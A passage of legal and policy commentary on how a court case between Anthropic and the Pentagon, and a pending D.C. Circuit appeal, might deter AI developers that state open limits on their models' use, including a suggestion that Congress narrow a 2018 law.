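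How much the case should deter a developer therefore depends largely on the D.C. Circuit. Lin's judgment protects a company from the broadest measures, although Anthropic had to sue within days and litigate for months to get that protection. If the ruling in Washington stands, a developer must still weigh the risk that the Pentagon will treat an openly stated limit as a security threat. A small developer that earns most of its money through defence contractors might go out of business before it could win an appeal against the designation. Congress could remove much of that risk by limiting the 2018 law to covert or deceptive acts, which is how Henderson read it. The Pentagon would still be free to buy models from another company.
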